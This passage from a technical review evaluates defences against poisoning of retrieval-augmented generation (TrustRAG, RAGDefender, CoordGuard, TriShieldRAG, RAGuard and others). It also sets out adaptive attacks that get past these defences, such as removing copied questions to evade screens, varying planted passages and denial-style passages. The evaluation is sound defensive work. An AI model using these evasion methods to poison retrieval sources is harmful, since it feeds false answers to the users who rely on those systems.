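TrustRAG first converts the retrieved passages to vectors, clusters them with K-means, and removes suspiciously tight clusters, on the assumption that passages written by one attacker for one question tend to resemble each other. The reader model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and resolves any conflicts.

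In AstuteRAG, the model first writes notes on the question from what it learned in training. It then sorts these notes and the retrieved passages into groups whose contents agree, and answers from the group that seems most reliable. A correct passage outside that group has no effect on the answer.

InstructRAG does not remove any retrieved passages, so all the correct evidence stays in the context along with any poisoned passages. The model first explains how passages lead to the known answers for a set of questions. It then uses those explanations as examples or training data to reason in the same way about new questions.

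### Does filtering lose more when there is little poison?

Si and colleagues designed SeCon-RAG to discard less. It removes a passage before retrieval only if two tests both flag it. One test looks for tight clusters, as TrustRAG does. For the other, a language model extracts the people, things and relations in each passage and compares them with those in ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. (The printed formula for the cluster test flags passages far from the centre of their cluster, which is the opposite of what the text describes.)

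In the second stage, after retrieval, the model checks whether each passage fits the question, the other passages and its own knowledge, and discards any it labels poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant. Requiring two tests to agree protects evidence in the first stage, but the second could still remove a lone correct passage because it contradicts the rest.

Si and colleagues tested five readers on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The table averages their 15 results for each method, at two levels of poisoning:

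| Defence | Right, clean | Right, 20% poison | Attack success, 20% | Right, 100% poison | Attack success, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 47.2% | 44.3% | 11.2% | 86.6% |
| InstructRAG | 76.3% | 58.1% | 37.0% | 32.3% | 66.3% |
| AstuteRAG | 78.3% | 74.1% | 13.3% | 56.8% | 35.0% |
| TrustRAG | 81.8% | 77.0% | 12.4% | 76.7% | 2.9% |
| SeCon-RAG | 87.4% | 80.8% | 9.2% | 80.4% | 2.8% |

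TrustRAG has trouble with small amounts of poison. Its attack success rate was higher at 20% poison than at 100% in all 15 comparisons. The error is that it keeps poisoned passages, probably because one or two of them do not form a tight cluster. The results show little sign that it discards correct evidence. On the clean corpus, it was at least as accurate as the undefended system with every reader and dataset. SeCon-RAG's lead over TrustRAG is almost the same at 20% poison (3.8 points) as at 100% (3.7 points), but it should be larger at 20% if SeCon-RAG's main advantage is that it keeps evidence when poison is scarce. Its lead is larger on the clean corpus, at 5.6 points, which fits that claim better.

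None of these figures measures how many correct passages survive, and a reader can still answer correctly from memory when the evidence is lost. At 100% poison, the undefended readers were right only 11% of the time, so their contexts could have contained little usable evidence, but with TrustRAG they were right 77% of the time. Much of that accuracy probably came from what the readers learned in training. SeCon-RAG's advantage may also come more from its second stage than from its cautious first stage. With Mistral-12B on HotpotQA at 100% poison, switching off the first stage raised attack success from 8% to 25%, while switching off the second raised it to 56%.

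Other tests found clearer harm. For example, TrustRAG lost accuracy on HotpotQA in the RSB benchmark and introduced failures in the tests by Dahal and Xiong.

### RAGDefender

RAGDefender also looks for passages that resemble each other, but it makes no calls to a language model. For questions that one passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It splits the retrieved passages into two clusters.
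2. It picks the five most heavily weighted words across all the passages. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of those words, it assumes that the larger cluster is planted, and otherwise the smaller one. The size of that cluster becomes the number of passages to remove.
3. It finds the most similar pairs of passages, ranks each passage by how often and how strongly it features in those pairs, and removes the required number from the top of the ranking.

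For questions that need several passages, the number to remove is instead the number of passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the overall level.

When GPT-4o answered NQ questions from 20 planted passages and five clean ones, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3% of the time with RAGDefender and 84% of the time with RobustRAG. GPT-4o answered 73% of questions correctly with RAGDefender and 18% with RobustRAG. This ratio of planted to clean passages is far outside the conditions that RobustRAG's certificate covers.

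Kim and colleagues also checked whether RAGDefender discards correct evidence. On the clean NQ data, it kept the right passage 97% of the time, and accuracy fell by 2% for Gemini and not measurably for the other reader models. With equal numbers of planted and genuine passages, it grouped a genuine passage with the planted ones in only 0.54% of cases.

The result with 20 planted passages is less reassuring. RAGDefender estimated an average of 21.4 planted passages and detected 94% of the planted ones. If that means 94% of the 20, it removed about 18.8 planted passages and 2.6 of the five honest ones. The high accuracy suggests that the correct passage often survived, though the reader models may also have answered some questions from their training.

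The test conditions also favoured the filter. Each NQ question came with one correct passage and four off-topic ones, so no two honest passages supported the same answer. On MS-MARCO, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between honest ones. In a real corpus, three honest passages might all name Dix, and they would resemble each other too. This kind of filter may therefore be more likely to remove well-supported evidence than a lone correct passage, the reverse of what happens with a majority vote.

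Kim and colleagues then changed the attack to get around their own defence. These are attack success rates on MS-MARCO with two planted passages for each honest one. Discern-and-Answer is Hong and colleagues' method.

| Change to the planted passages | RAGDefender | RobustRAG | Discern-and-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated positions in the embedding space | 5% | 76% | 42% |
| Synonyms | 12% | 73% | 41% |
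| New sentence structures | 8% | 79% | 38% |
| All of these combined | 13% | 80% | 45% |

The most successful change was to make the planted passages less similar to each other. This attack succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% against an undefended system. The ordinary attack succeeded about 7% of the time at this ratio, averaged over six readers, so adapting the attack roughly doubled its success rate. In a separate test on NQ, the attacker planted ten passages for every honest one, in several groups that each gave a different wrong answer, and succeeded 18% of the time.

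These tests show that simple rewording is not enough to defeat RAGDefender. Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. They report only attack success rates for these tests, which don't show whether the correct passage stayed in the context. They also report inconsistent results with more than ten retrieved passages.

### Agreement as a sign of coordination

Li, Guo and Xu (2027) argue in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* that agreement among sources, which usually makes people trust a claim more, can be a warning sign in a poisoned context. To succeed, planted passages must be close enough to the question for the retriever to return them and must push the same claim, so they tend to lie close to each other even when their wording differs. If enough of them reach the context, a vote among its passages favours the attacker's claim.

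Their detector, CoordGuard, looks for this pattern. It takes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between each pair of passages and multiplies it by the lower of their two similarities to the question, $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$W_{ij} = S_{ij}\,\min(s_i, s_j)$$

Suppose two Newton passages have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the carol question and 0.9 to each other. Their weight is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A Dix passage at 0.8 and a tune passage at 0.5, with a similarity of 0.6 to each other, get a weight of 0.30. CoordGuard links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that context, and treats every set of linked passages as a candidate group $C$. It scores each group by

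$$\Phi(C) = (\text{mean } S_{ij}) \times (\text{mean } s_i) \times \log(1+|C|)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of passages in the group. In one mode it always removes the group with the highest score. In the other it removes that group only if the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using clean retrievals.

Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 NQ questions per run, planted three passages for each, and gave the top five retrieved passages to Qwen2.5-7B. The last column of the table covers only questions where at least one planted passage reached the top five.

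| Defence | Right, clean | Right, attacked | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 29.9% | 18.7% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 16.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, always removes | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, threshold | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

Always removing the top group lowered the rate at which the reader gave the attacker's answer by 41 percentage points, but it raised accuracy under attack by only four points and lowered accuracy on the clean corpus by almost 14. In this experiment, removing the poison usually did not restore the correct answer. Of the questions on which the attack had originally worked, the reader then answered 21% correctly and 61% with an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's.

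In a control that deleted the same number of passages at random, the reader got 24.6% of clean questions right, compared with 19.2% with CoordGuard. On a clean corpus, CoordGuard was therefore worse than random deletion at keeping useful passages, because correct evidence is also close to the question and often close to other passages on the same fact. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard lowered clean accuracy, all the support for the answer came from a single source whose passages formed the group it removed.

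The loss in clean accuracy depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, always removing the group lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and reduced attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%. With the threshold, CoordGuard lost little clean accuracy on NQ but let through twice as many attacks.

CoordGuard also misses poisoned passages that do not form a group. In an experiment that held the question and the clean evidence fixed, attacks succeeded against it 21.3% of the time with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. In a separate test, planted passages written to be less coordinated raised attack success to 29.0%.

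The detector does not check whether passages agree, despite the paper's title. When each of the three planted passages gave a different wrong answer, the detector still found a linked group in 94.4% of cases. Varying the claims is therefore a harder way for an attacker to hide, but honest sources that disagree about fasting and diabetes would probably also look suspicious.

Li and colleagues also reran SeCon-RAG and measured 40.7% attack success, against 15.3% for CoordGuard. However, they describe SeCon-RAG as keeping the more consistent of two clusters, which is not the procedure in the original paper, so the comparison may be unfair.

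### A target rate for keeping relevant evidence

None of these filters lets a developer choose in advance how much evidence to keep. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples. The developer collects a *calibration set* of questions and short text snippets, with each snippet labelled as relevant or not. A scoring function then scores each snippet, and a lower score means a better match to the question.

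To keep at least a share $1-\alpha$ of relevant snippets, the developer sorts the scores of the $n$ relevant ones and uses the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the cutoff, counting from the lowest. With 99 relevant snippets and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. The filter then keeps every new snippet that scores no higher. If the new relevant snippets are *exchangeable* with the calibration ones, meaning that they could have been shuffled together without changing the probabilities, a new relevant snippet is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the old ones. It therefore passes with a probability of at least 90%.

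Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on two collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, with separate topics for calibration and testing. The filter met its targets on both. They describe the overall saving as a two- to threefold reduction in context, though it was smaller at strict targets. On NeuCLIR, one scoring function used embeddings and the other asked GPT-4o to rate each snippet:

| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Context removed, embeddings | Context removed, GPT-4o |
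|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 46.5% |
| 90% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| 80% | 52.8% | 57.8% |

By comparison, keeping the 30 best snippets per question removed 30% of the context but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. The answers' factual quality score rose from 0.69 to between 0.70 and 0.72 at the two stricter targets and did not change significantly at the 80% target.

The guarantee covers relevant snippets on average, not every question. If a question needs two snippets and the filter has an independent 90% chance of keeping each, it keeps both only 81% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many poisoned passages the filter keeps. Attackers write these passages to match the question, so they will tend to score well and pass.

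The experiments did not include poisoning, but an attack could break the guarantee by violating its assumption of exchangeability. This filter scores each snippet separately, so adding a planted passage does not by itself change the score of a legitimate one. But an attacker could target questions whose correct evidence is worded unlike the question, as with the passage on Dix's early life. The relevant snippets for those questions would score worse than the ones in the calibration set, and the filter could keep far fewer than 90% of them while still meeting its target on ordinary questions.

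Poison in the calibration set can also make the filter discard evidence. Suppose an attacker adds 100 planted snippets to the 99 honest ones, the labeller wrongly marks them as relevant, and they all get lower (better) scores than the honest ones. The cutoff is then the 180th lowest of 199 scores, which is the 80th lowest honest score. The filter still appears to keep 90% of relevant snippets, but it keeps only about 80% of the honest ones.

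### What shortened contexts do to comparisons between readers

A compressor can lose evidence without deleting a whole passage, as Bala found when packing text into a small prompt. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, show that compression can also change which reader seems better, and by how much. They gave 20 readers the same 500 HotpotQA questions, first with the original paragraphs and then with versions shortened by the RECOMP compressor. Every reader received the same shortened text.

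With the original paragraphs, the best reader scored 31.8 points higher than the worst. Compression narrowed the gap between them to 7.8 points, because the weaker reader gained 23.8 points and the stronger one lost 0.2. Average accuracy rose by 7.4 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss that compression did not help the strongest reader.

That average combines many gains and losses. Compression corrected 19.1% of all answers, but 35.7% of the answers that had been right with the original text became wrong. The study does not establish why. The compressor may have cut the necessary sentence, or kept it but removed the context that made it clear. Finding out would require checking whether the shortened text still contains the evidence.

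Compressors differ in how much of the gap between the best and worst readers they preserve. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's tests on the same questions and readers, EXIT preserved 83.6% of the gap and RECOMP preserved 24.5%, though the 95% interval for RECOMP runs from about zero to 38%. They did not test poisoned contexts, but their results are a reason to compare two readers' robustness on both the full and the compressed text, because compression could hide a difference in how well the readers handle conflicting passages.

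### Recovering evidence with new searches

After a filter removes passages, the system can replace them with lower-ranked ones. Li and colleagues tried this with CoordGuard. On questions where the attack had originally worked, the share of right answers rose from 21.0% to 40.2%. On clean questions where the filter had removed a harmless group, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 27.9%, above the 21.9% without a filter. But in the main version of this test, the attacker's passages were never among the candidate replacements. When they forced the deleted passages back in as replacements, the attacker's answer returned on 75.9% of questions.

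Refilling cannot help if the original search did not find the evidence. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) therefore uses a language model to direct a new search. The model lists the competing answers, picks an unresolved fact that would decide between them, and searches for that fact. It can use the results to write another search, and it abstains if the evidence still does not decide between the answers.

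Repeating a search for the birthplace of the carol's author may return the same planted pages. A search for the carol's author could find the passage that names Dix, and a second search for Dix's birthplace could find the biography. In the earlier condition $r+m\le k$, a new search changes both the rank $r$ of the correct passage and the number $m$ of planted passages above it. Pages written to match the original question may rank poorly for the new one, however many copies the attacker has planted.

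Zhao and colleagues prove that their method succeeds when a question is *separable*, which requires three things:

- The corpus contains records that settle the answer.
- A limited number of searches, each aimed at a fact the answer depends on, would bring up those records among the top results.
- Repeating or rephrasing the original question the same number of times would not.

On such questions, a system that makes the right searches and answers only when it has found the records is always right, while one that searches by repeating the question is never right. The proof is short because the conditions assume most of the result. Experiments are needed to show whether a model makes the right searches.

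Zhao and colleagues tested this on 48 invented cases about fictional people and archives, so that the model could not answer from memory. Each case began with several pages that supported the same false answer, while the decisive record was elsewhere in the corpus. The system was limited to two searches with three results each. The control used the same model and limits but wrote ordinary search queries.

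| | Premise searches | Ordinary searches |
|---|---|---|
| Found the decisive evidence | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Right answers | 45 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 |
| Right when one record was enough | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Right when two linked records were needed | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The whole difference came from cases that needed two linked records. In seven of the eight cases that only the premise searches solved, the first search found the name of an archive or a rule, and the second search used it. The ordinary searches stayed with broad terms and returned more of the planted pages, though they solved one case that the premise searches missed. Adapted versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG, which could not search again, got none of the 48 cases right. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time, and TrustRAG abstained on half.

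The advantage over ordinary searches is modest ($p = 0.039$), and in two small development tests it nearly or completely disappeared because the initial pages contained enough clues for ordinary queries to work. The premise searches also produced almost twice as much model output and took 60% longer. The experiment used only templated cases, one model and a simple word-matching retriever. The planted pages targeted the original question, so the experiment did not test an attacker who expected a second search for Dix's birthplace and planted pages for that search as well.

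## How results change when the attacker adapts

An attacker who expects a system to search again can plant pages for the second search too. Most tests of defences leave out this kind of response because they use an attack that predates the defence. *Adaptive probing* means changing the attack in response to the defence, or to how the system behaves, and recording how much each measure changes.

Security researchers came to insist on testing defences against adaptive attackers after a series of failures. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, recount three of them from research on inputs that attackers alter to fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detection methods by optimising against each one. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven only hid the information an attacker would use to look for weaknesses.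 Tramèr and colleagues then defeated thirteen more defences. These failures are a good reason to test RAG defences in the same way, but the work dates from 2017 to 2020 and did not involve retrieval, so it does not show how they will perform.

### Four resources and the curves to plot

An attacker can draw on four resources, and a result is hard to interpret if several of them change at once. The experimenter should vary one and hold the others fixed:

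| Resource | Horizontal axis of the curve |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the question's wording | Share of the question's terms that the attacker knows |
| Poison budget | Planted passages per question |
| Feedback | Number of times the attacker can query the system and revise the passages |
| Knowledge of the defence | None, a general description, the full method, access to its scores |

The vertical axis shows evidence survival, with separate lines for poison exposure, correct answers and attack success. These measures can move in different directions. For example, if attackers stop copying the question into planted passages to get past a filter, those passages may also rank lower and push out less evidence.

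The curves can take three shapes. In a *gradual decline*, results get a little worse each time the resource increases. A *threshold* curve stays flat and then drops sharply, as in the five-passage vote for Dix, which two planted passages cannot overturn but three can. In a *layer collapse*, one part of the defence stops nearly every attack, so the other parts look sound until the attacker gets past it and the defence depends on them alone.

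By the displacement formula, each question loses its evidence at a particular number of planted passages. That number varies between questions, so average survival can fall gradually and hide the individual thresholds. To keep them visible, the experimenter can record the smallest number of planted passages at which each question loses its evidence.

In the stress test on SciFact, poison exposure more than doubled when the attacker knew four of a query's terms instead of two.

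### TriShieldRAG and the layer that did all the work

TriShieldRAG is a defence with three layers:

- The *screen* checks each passage separately. It looks for repetitive wording and for signs of planted text, such as a word-for-word copy of the target question, and blocks any passage that scores 0.5 or more.
- The *trust score* rates each retrieved passage by its source label (45% of the score), its agreement with the other passages (35%) and its retrieval score (20%). The system drops passages below 0.35.
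- The *panel* consists of Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, which all answer from the remaining passages. If at least two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches once more and takes a final vote.

Mohanty and colleagues attacked it with the published PoisonedRAG texts, using 100 questions per corpus, five planted passages per question and a top-k of five. They then ran an adaptive version that kept the same texts but left the target question out of each passage and its title. This attacker knows one fact about the screen, does no optimisation and never queries a model. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three or four trials:

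| Corpus and attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| NQ, original | 79% | 1% |
| NQ, reformatted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, reformatted | 86% | 85% |

Against the original attack on NQ, the screen provided almost all of the protection. All 500 planted passages scored exactly 0.500, entirely because of the rule about copied questions, and the screen blocked them only because it blocks scores equal to the threshold as well as those above it. Without the copied question, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, and the screen missed all 500. It also missed all 500 on HotpotQA and on MS-MARCO, where the researchers did not measure attack success. A third detector inside the screen, meant to flag passages with unusual embeddings, never ran because nobody had fitted it to the corpus.

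Leaving out the question lowered the attack's success against the undefended system on NQ from 79% to 56%, presumably because the passages ranked lower without it, although Mohanty and colleagues write that the attacker loses nothing by omitting it. In the carol example, the undefended system named John Newton in all four trials of the original attack and in none of the reformatted one.

TriShieldRAG gives no protection against the reformatted attack, which succeeds 62% of the time on NQ with the defence and 56% without it. But a defence can still have some value if it forces attackers to use a weaker attack. An attacker facing an undefended system would choose the original attack and succeed 79% of the time on NQ. With the defence in place, the better of the two attacks succeeds 62% of the time. On HotpotQA, the defence lowers the best rate from 89% to 85%. These reductions probably overstate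 the benefit, since a more capable attacker would look for wording that passes the screen and still ranks highly.

### Did the defence make things worse?

On NQ, the defended system gave the attacker's answer six percentage points more often than the undefended one. For example, when asked who proposed evolution in 1859, the defended system answered "Albert Einstein" in all four trials under the reformatted attack, while the undefended system never did.

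Mohanty and colleagues explain that the trust score had begun to favour planted passages, so the second search threw out honest ones and the panel voted on what was left. They also ran a fixed-context test in which they set the number of planted passages themselves, and it gives this explanation little support:

| Planted passages out of five | Attacker's answer | Average agreement in the panel | Questions on which the second search dropped an honest passage |
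|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The second search dropped honest passages most often when there was no attack. Three models can word the same fact differently, and the system treats this as disagreement. With three or more planted passages, the second search never dropped an honest one, so the loss of honest passages cannot explain the high success rates in those cases.

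A simpler possible explanation is that the defended system took a vote among three models, while the undefended system used only one. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer but the two smaller models outvoted it. Giving the undefended context to the same panel would have separated the effect of the filtering from that of the vote. The defended system did one point better on HotpotQA, so there is no sign that the defence does harm in general.

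The last column is the paper's closest measure of evidence survival, but it counts honest passages, which do not always contain the answer.

### How two passages out of five can look like a majority

The agreement part of the trust score measures how many of a passage's words also appear in the other retrieved passages. If $V_i(v)$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs in passage $i$, and $|d_i|$ is the number of words in that passage, then

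$$c(d_i) = \min\left[1,\; \frac{1}{|d_i|}\sum_v \min\Big(V_i(v),\ \sum_{j\neq i} V_j(v)\Big)\right]$$

Suppose an attacker plants two of the five passages, and both credit Newton and share 18 of their 20 words. Each scores at least 0.9 because at least 90% of its words appear in another passage. The three accurate passages describe Dix, the tune and the carol's publication in different words, so only 8 of the 20 words in each might appear in the other passages, for a score of 0.4. The planted passages would then look like the consensus even though they are outnumbered.

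Mohanty and colleagues had assumed that planted passages would outscore honest ones once they made up more than half of the context. The measured thresholds were shares of 0.214 on NQ, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO. In a context of five passages, where each passage is a share of 0.2, this means two planted passages on NQ and HotpotQA, and three on MS-MARCO. The assumption implied three, so it was off by one passage on two of the corpora. The gap would grow with a longer context. If the same thresholds held for 20 passages, it would take 5, 6 and 12 planted passages respectively, compared with the 11 implied by the assumption.

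MS-MARCO is probably more resistant because its web snippets share a lot of stock wording, which raises the scores of honest passages. That explanation doesn't fit HotpotQA, where honest passages agree less with each other than on NQ but the reversal comes slightly later. The researchers proposed a formula based on shared vocabulary that predicted a value below 0.214 for MS-MARCO, but they withdrew it because the measured value was more than twice that. A developer who uses this kind of score has to measure the reversal on the system's own corpus.

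The planted passages in these tests also had a source label that identified them as poisoned, which the defence would not have in practice. The label lowered their trust scores by 0.18 relative to passages from an unknown source. Even with this penalty, when four of the five passages were planted, the most trusted passage was a planted one on 63% of HotpotQA questions, 32% of NQ questions and 12% of MS-MARCO questions. An attacker who publishes under an ordinary label would avoid this penalty.

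### Three models that read the same context

A vote among models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of repeating a false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them repeat it is

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 21.6\%$$

If they always fail on the same questions, the chance stays at 30% and the vote adds nothing.

Mohanty and colleagues chose models from three companies, hoping their errors would be independent. But all three read the same passages, so a context full of false claims misleads them together. In the fixed-context test, average agreement was highest (0.96) when all five passages were planted, and the panel then gave the attacker's answer on 99% of questions. The second search starts only when the models disagree, so it rarely starts in this case. Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG's design sounder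 because each of its votes comes from a different passage.

### How approximate search affects the poison share

Comparing a question with every vector in a large corpus is slow, so many systems use approximate search. TriShieldRAG's index sorts the NQ vectors into 6,550 cells and searches only those nearest to the question. This can miss an honest passage that a full search would have found, but it is less likely to miss a planted one, which the attacker has written to lie close to the question. If $m$ of the $k$ passages are planted, and the approximate search finds a share $\rho$ of the honest ones that a full search would return, the paper's formula for the resulting poison share is

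$$\text{poison share} = \frac{m}{m + \rho\,(k-m)}$$

With one planted passage and a top-k of five, this gives:

| Cells searched | Recall compared with a full search | Poison share in the paper | Poison share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.263 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

The first row of the paper's table lists 0.263 for a recall of 0.72, but the formula gives $1/(1+0.72\times 4)=0.258$. A value of 0.263 would require a recall of 0.70. Both values are above the NQ reversal point of 0.214, so the correction does not affect the paper's warning that a developer who searches fewer cells to save time can push the system past that point.

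A more serious problem is that the formula assumes each missed passage leaves an empty place. A search that always returns five passages will fill that place with the next-best one, so the poison share stays at one in five. The main risk is that the missed passage was the correct evidence. If the search also misses it on the clean corpus, evidence availability falls but the evidence survival rate doesn't change.

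### Rewording a passage is not always adapting it

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for its own defence, RAGuard. (A separate defence from 2026 has the same name.) RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of five and removes any that fail one of three tests. Two of the tests use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. One flags a passage if its two halves differ too much in perplexity, and the other flags it if either half's perplexity is too high. The third test flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. The reader model receives the best five of the remaining passages.

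The researchers designed two attacks that they call adaptive. In one, GPT-4 wrote new planted texts, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand. Accuracy stayed at 97% or above on all five question sets. The table shows the share of planted passages that RAGuard missed on three of them:

| | Original PoisonedRAG | GPT-4 rewrites | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 3.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.6% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
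| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

The GPT-4 rewrites got past the filter about as often as the original texts, and the human rewrites less often. Neither attack used the filter's scores to choose or revise a passage. They therefore test whether RAGuard withstands rewording, and give little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who optimises against it. Mohanty and colleagues were stricter and ran the attack only if every planted passage first passed the screen. The tests in the RAGDefender and ReliabilityRAG papers also came closer to true adaptation, because they changed the property that each paper's own defence checks.

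RAGuard's theoretical guarantee depends on its three tests failing independently. It multiplies their miss rates, so if each test misses 30% of planted passages, all three together should miss only 2.7%. But two of the tests use the same pair of perplexity values, and fluent writing could defeat both. In the worst case, all three tests miss the same passages, and the combined miss rate is still 30%.

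*Divide and Doubt* independently tested the RAGuard defense on HotpotQA with three reader models. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 4% to 8% of questions, while the paper's own attack, designed without feedback from RAGuard, succeeded on 57% to 70%.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of planted passages per question. Accuracy was stable up to seven and then began to fall, while the share of planted passages that RAGuard caught hardly changed. They explain that most questions have no more than five relevant clean passages, so a larger attack crowds them out of the 15 candidates. By the displacement formula, seven planted passages at the top leave room for evidence at clean ranks 1 to 8, and twelve leave room only for ranks 1 to 3. This suggests that evidence was lost before the filter ran, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure survival. The closest figure they report is the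 share of clean passages that the filter removed, which rose on NQ from 2.8% under the original attack to 9.7% under the GPT-4 rewrites.

### New attacks on unchanged defences

An attacker who only chooses between existing attacks can still benefit from knowing the defence. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks, each with one planted passage, against five defences. Their own attack, DenialRAG, uses a passage that states the right answer, calls it a mistake and gives the attacker's answer instead. In the carol example, the passage would mention Dix only to reject him. When they removed the denial and left only the false claim, the attack's success rate fell by about 17 percentage points on average.

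The table averages the attack success rates of AuthChain and direct injection over six reader models and three question sets. AuthChain supports the false answer with invented citations, while direct injection, a simpler attack, just states it.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Direct injection | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Paraphrasing | 49% | 64% | 73% | 71% | 67% |
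| InstructRAG | 30% | 40% | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 44% | 64% | 61% | 44% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 40% | 26% | 39% | 47% |
| RobustRAG | 19% | 19% | 19% | 20% | 18% |

DenialRAG does best on average against an undefended system, but against TrustRAG it scores 20 points lower than direct injection. An attacker who knows a system uses TrustRAG would therefore switch attacks, and a developer who tested TrustRAG only against DenialRAG would underestimate the risk. The attacker in this study does not know which defence is in use, so none of the five attacks is tailored to one. A passage written to defeat TrustRAG might do better than any of them.

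The results also depend heavily on the reader model. Against the AstuteRAG defense, the DenialRAG attack succeeded on 8% of questions when the reader was GPT-5.2 and about 79% when it was Mistral-7B.

RobustRAG's attack success rates are low and almost the same for every attack. This fits its design, because one planted passage controls only one vote, however persuasive it is. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack, but there is no way to tell without a run of RobustRAG that has no planted passages.

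Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success, which they measure by substring matching. Substring matching may be especially unreliable for DenialRAG, because its passage prompts the reader to discuss both answers. The attack would also defeat a survival check based on string matching, because every DenialRAG passage contains the right answer.

### Poison spread over several passages

Several filters look for planted passages that resemble each other, and an attacker can respond by making them differ. In *Divide and Doubt*, four of the five planted passages support the false answer in different styles and with different arguments, while the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. Its design uses general knowledge of how such filters work, but no scores or decisions from any particular one. These are its results on HotpotQA, averaged over three readers, with five passages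 in the context and no access to the retriever:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% |
| AstuteRAG | 48% | 63% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |

The new attack does little better than PoisonedRAG when there is no defence, so nearly all its advantage comes from getting past filters. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still stop most attempts, but RAGuard loses most of its protection. The last four defences had already failed against the ordinary attack, probably because most or all of the five retrieved passages were planted. RobustRAG did well against a single planted passage in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, but here it faced up to five, far more than its certificate covers.

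*Divide and Doubt* also reports survival after filtering, but only for the planted passages, not for correct evidence. On average, 90.5% of the planted passages survived a filter like those in TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. Without the limits on shared wording between passages, 42.9% survived, and attack success against those two defences fell from 43.6% to 26.5%.

Attack success rose gradually from 52.8% with two poisoned passages to 58.8% with three, 60.4% with four and 64.7% with five. These figures are averages over nine systems, including one with no defence, so attack success on an individual system could still rise sharply at a particular number of passages.

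Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread the false claim more thinly. For each question, they planted five passages, each about 120 words long and roughly 80% ordinary text. One passage might stress details that make the false answer plausible, another might treat it as background knowledge, and only one states it fairly directly. A person or filter that checks the passages one at a time finds little wrong with any of them, but the reader model receives several together.

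Across 108 system configurations, Pereira and colleagues found that the attack works through this accumulation rather than through one dominant passage. A larger $k$ and more poisoned databases made several planted passages more likely to appear together. Raising $k$ from 2 to 5, for example, makes room for all five planted passages instead of two. Additional clean databases and stronger retrievers could reduce the planted passages' influence. The study measured poison exposure, correct answers, abstentions and attack success, but not whether the correct evidence stayed in the context, so it cannot show whether a larger $k$ preserves enough of that evidence to offset the additional planted passages.

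### Feedback from repeated queries

An attacker who can use the system can plant a passage, ask the target question, read the answer and revise the passage. *Divide and Doubt* mentions one such attack, RIPRAG, which learns from the target system's responses. But the attacker in that paper's own tests gets no such feedback, and neither do the attackers in the tests of TriShieldRAG, RAGuard and DenialRAG. These tests therefore can't show how attack success changes with the number of queries.

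A simple calculation shows why that curve matters. If each new version of a passage has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions works is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n$$

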